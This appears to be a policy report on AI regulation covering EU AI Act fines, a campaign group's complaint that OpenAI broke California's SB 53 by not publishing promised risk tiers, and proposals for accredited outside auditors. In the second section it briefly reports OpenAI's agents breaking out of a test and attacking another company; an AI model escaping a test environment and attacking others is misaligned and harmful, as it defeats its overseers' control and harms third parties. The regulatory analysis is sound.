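Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The fine is for breaking the Act, so a developer that ignores the code but meets its legal duties another way does not owe a fine.

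### The Midas Project's complaint

An American campaign group, the Midas Project, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own rules. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which promised to assess each new model and give it a tier from one to three for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

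OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for any of them. OpenAI had tested the models under its older *Preparedness Framework*, which does not include loss of control. The omission is awkward because OpenAI's agents had just broken out of a test and attacked another company.

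OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices match particular legal requirements. This may be accurate, but it doesn't explain where the promised tiers are. OpenAI could have assigned them privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them. If a court found three violations and imposed the maximum for each, the company would pay $3 million.

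The group had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI had released without certain safeguards. OpenAI argued that its rules required them only if a model with high hacking ability could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed this one could not. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and had clarified it in the model's safety report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and decided whether it applied to the model.

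Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, points out that SB 53 requires companies to follow rules they choose themselves. A developer can be caught skipping a specific test it promised to run, but can almost never be caught breaking a promise to "consider" the risk. American DNA laboratories found a similarly vague standard easy to meet. Strict enforcement of SB 53 could therefore lead companies to promise less, unless regulators also object to vague frameworks.

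### Licensed or accredited auditors

OpenAI itself wants rules that go beyond reporting and has proposed a federal framework that includes outside audits by certified assessors. An analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, objects that these assessors do not exist yet and that there are no agreed ways to measure some of the risks they would examine, including loss of control and AI that improves itself. The analyst expects that building all this would take several years, and criticizes the proposal for requiring audits without setting out the steps that have to come first.

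Accreditation would give somebody other than the developer a say in which evaluators are qualified. It could also set security standards, which matter because evaluators learn secrets that competitors and governments want. METR disclosed two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably want better assurance before handing over its training data.

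Licensing alone would not make auditors independent, as the false reports of Gujarat's licensed auditors showed. Strict requirements could also shrink a tiny field, leaving developers with two or three large firms that have the right certificates but little experience of AI.

Lawmakers could deal with the problems at OpenAI and Anthropic before a full accreditation system exists. They could require a developer to admit an outside team after a serious incident, let the team choose its own questions, and publicly answer each finding within a fixed period, as American agencies must after a GAO report. A public authority could choose the team from the few that exist, read the evidence the company redacted, and then at least tell the public whether it supports the conclusions.
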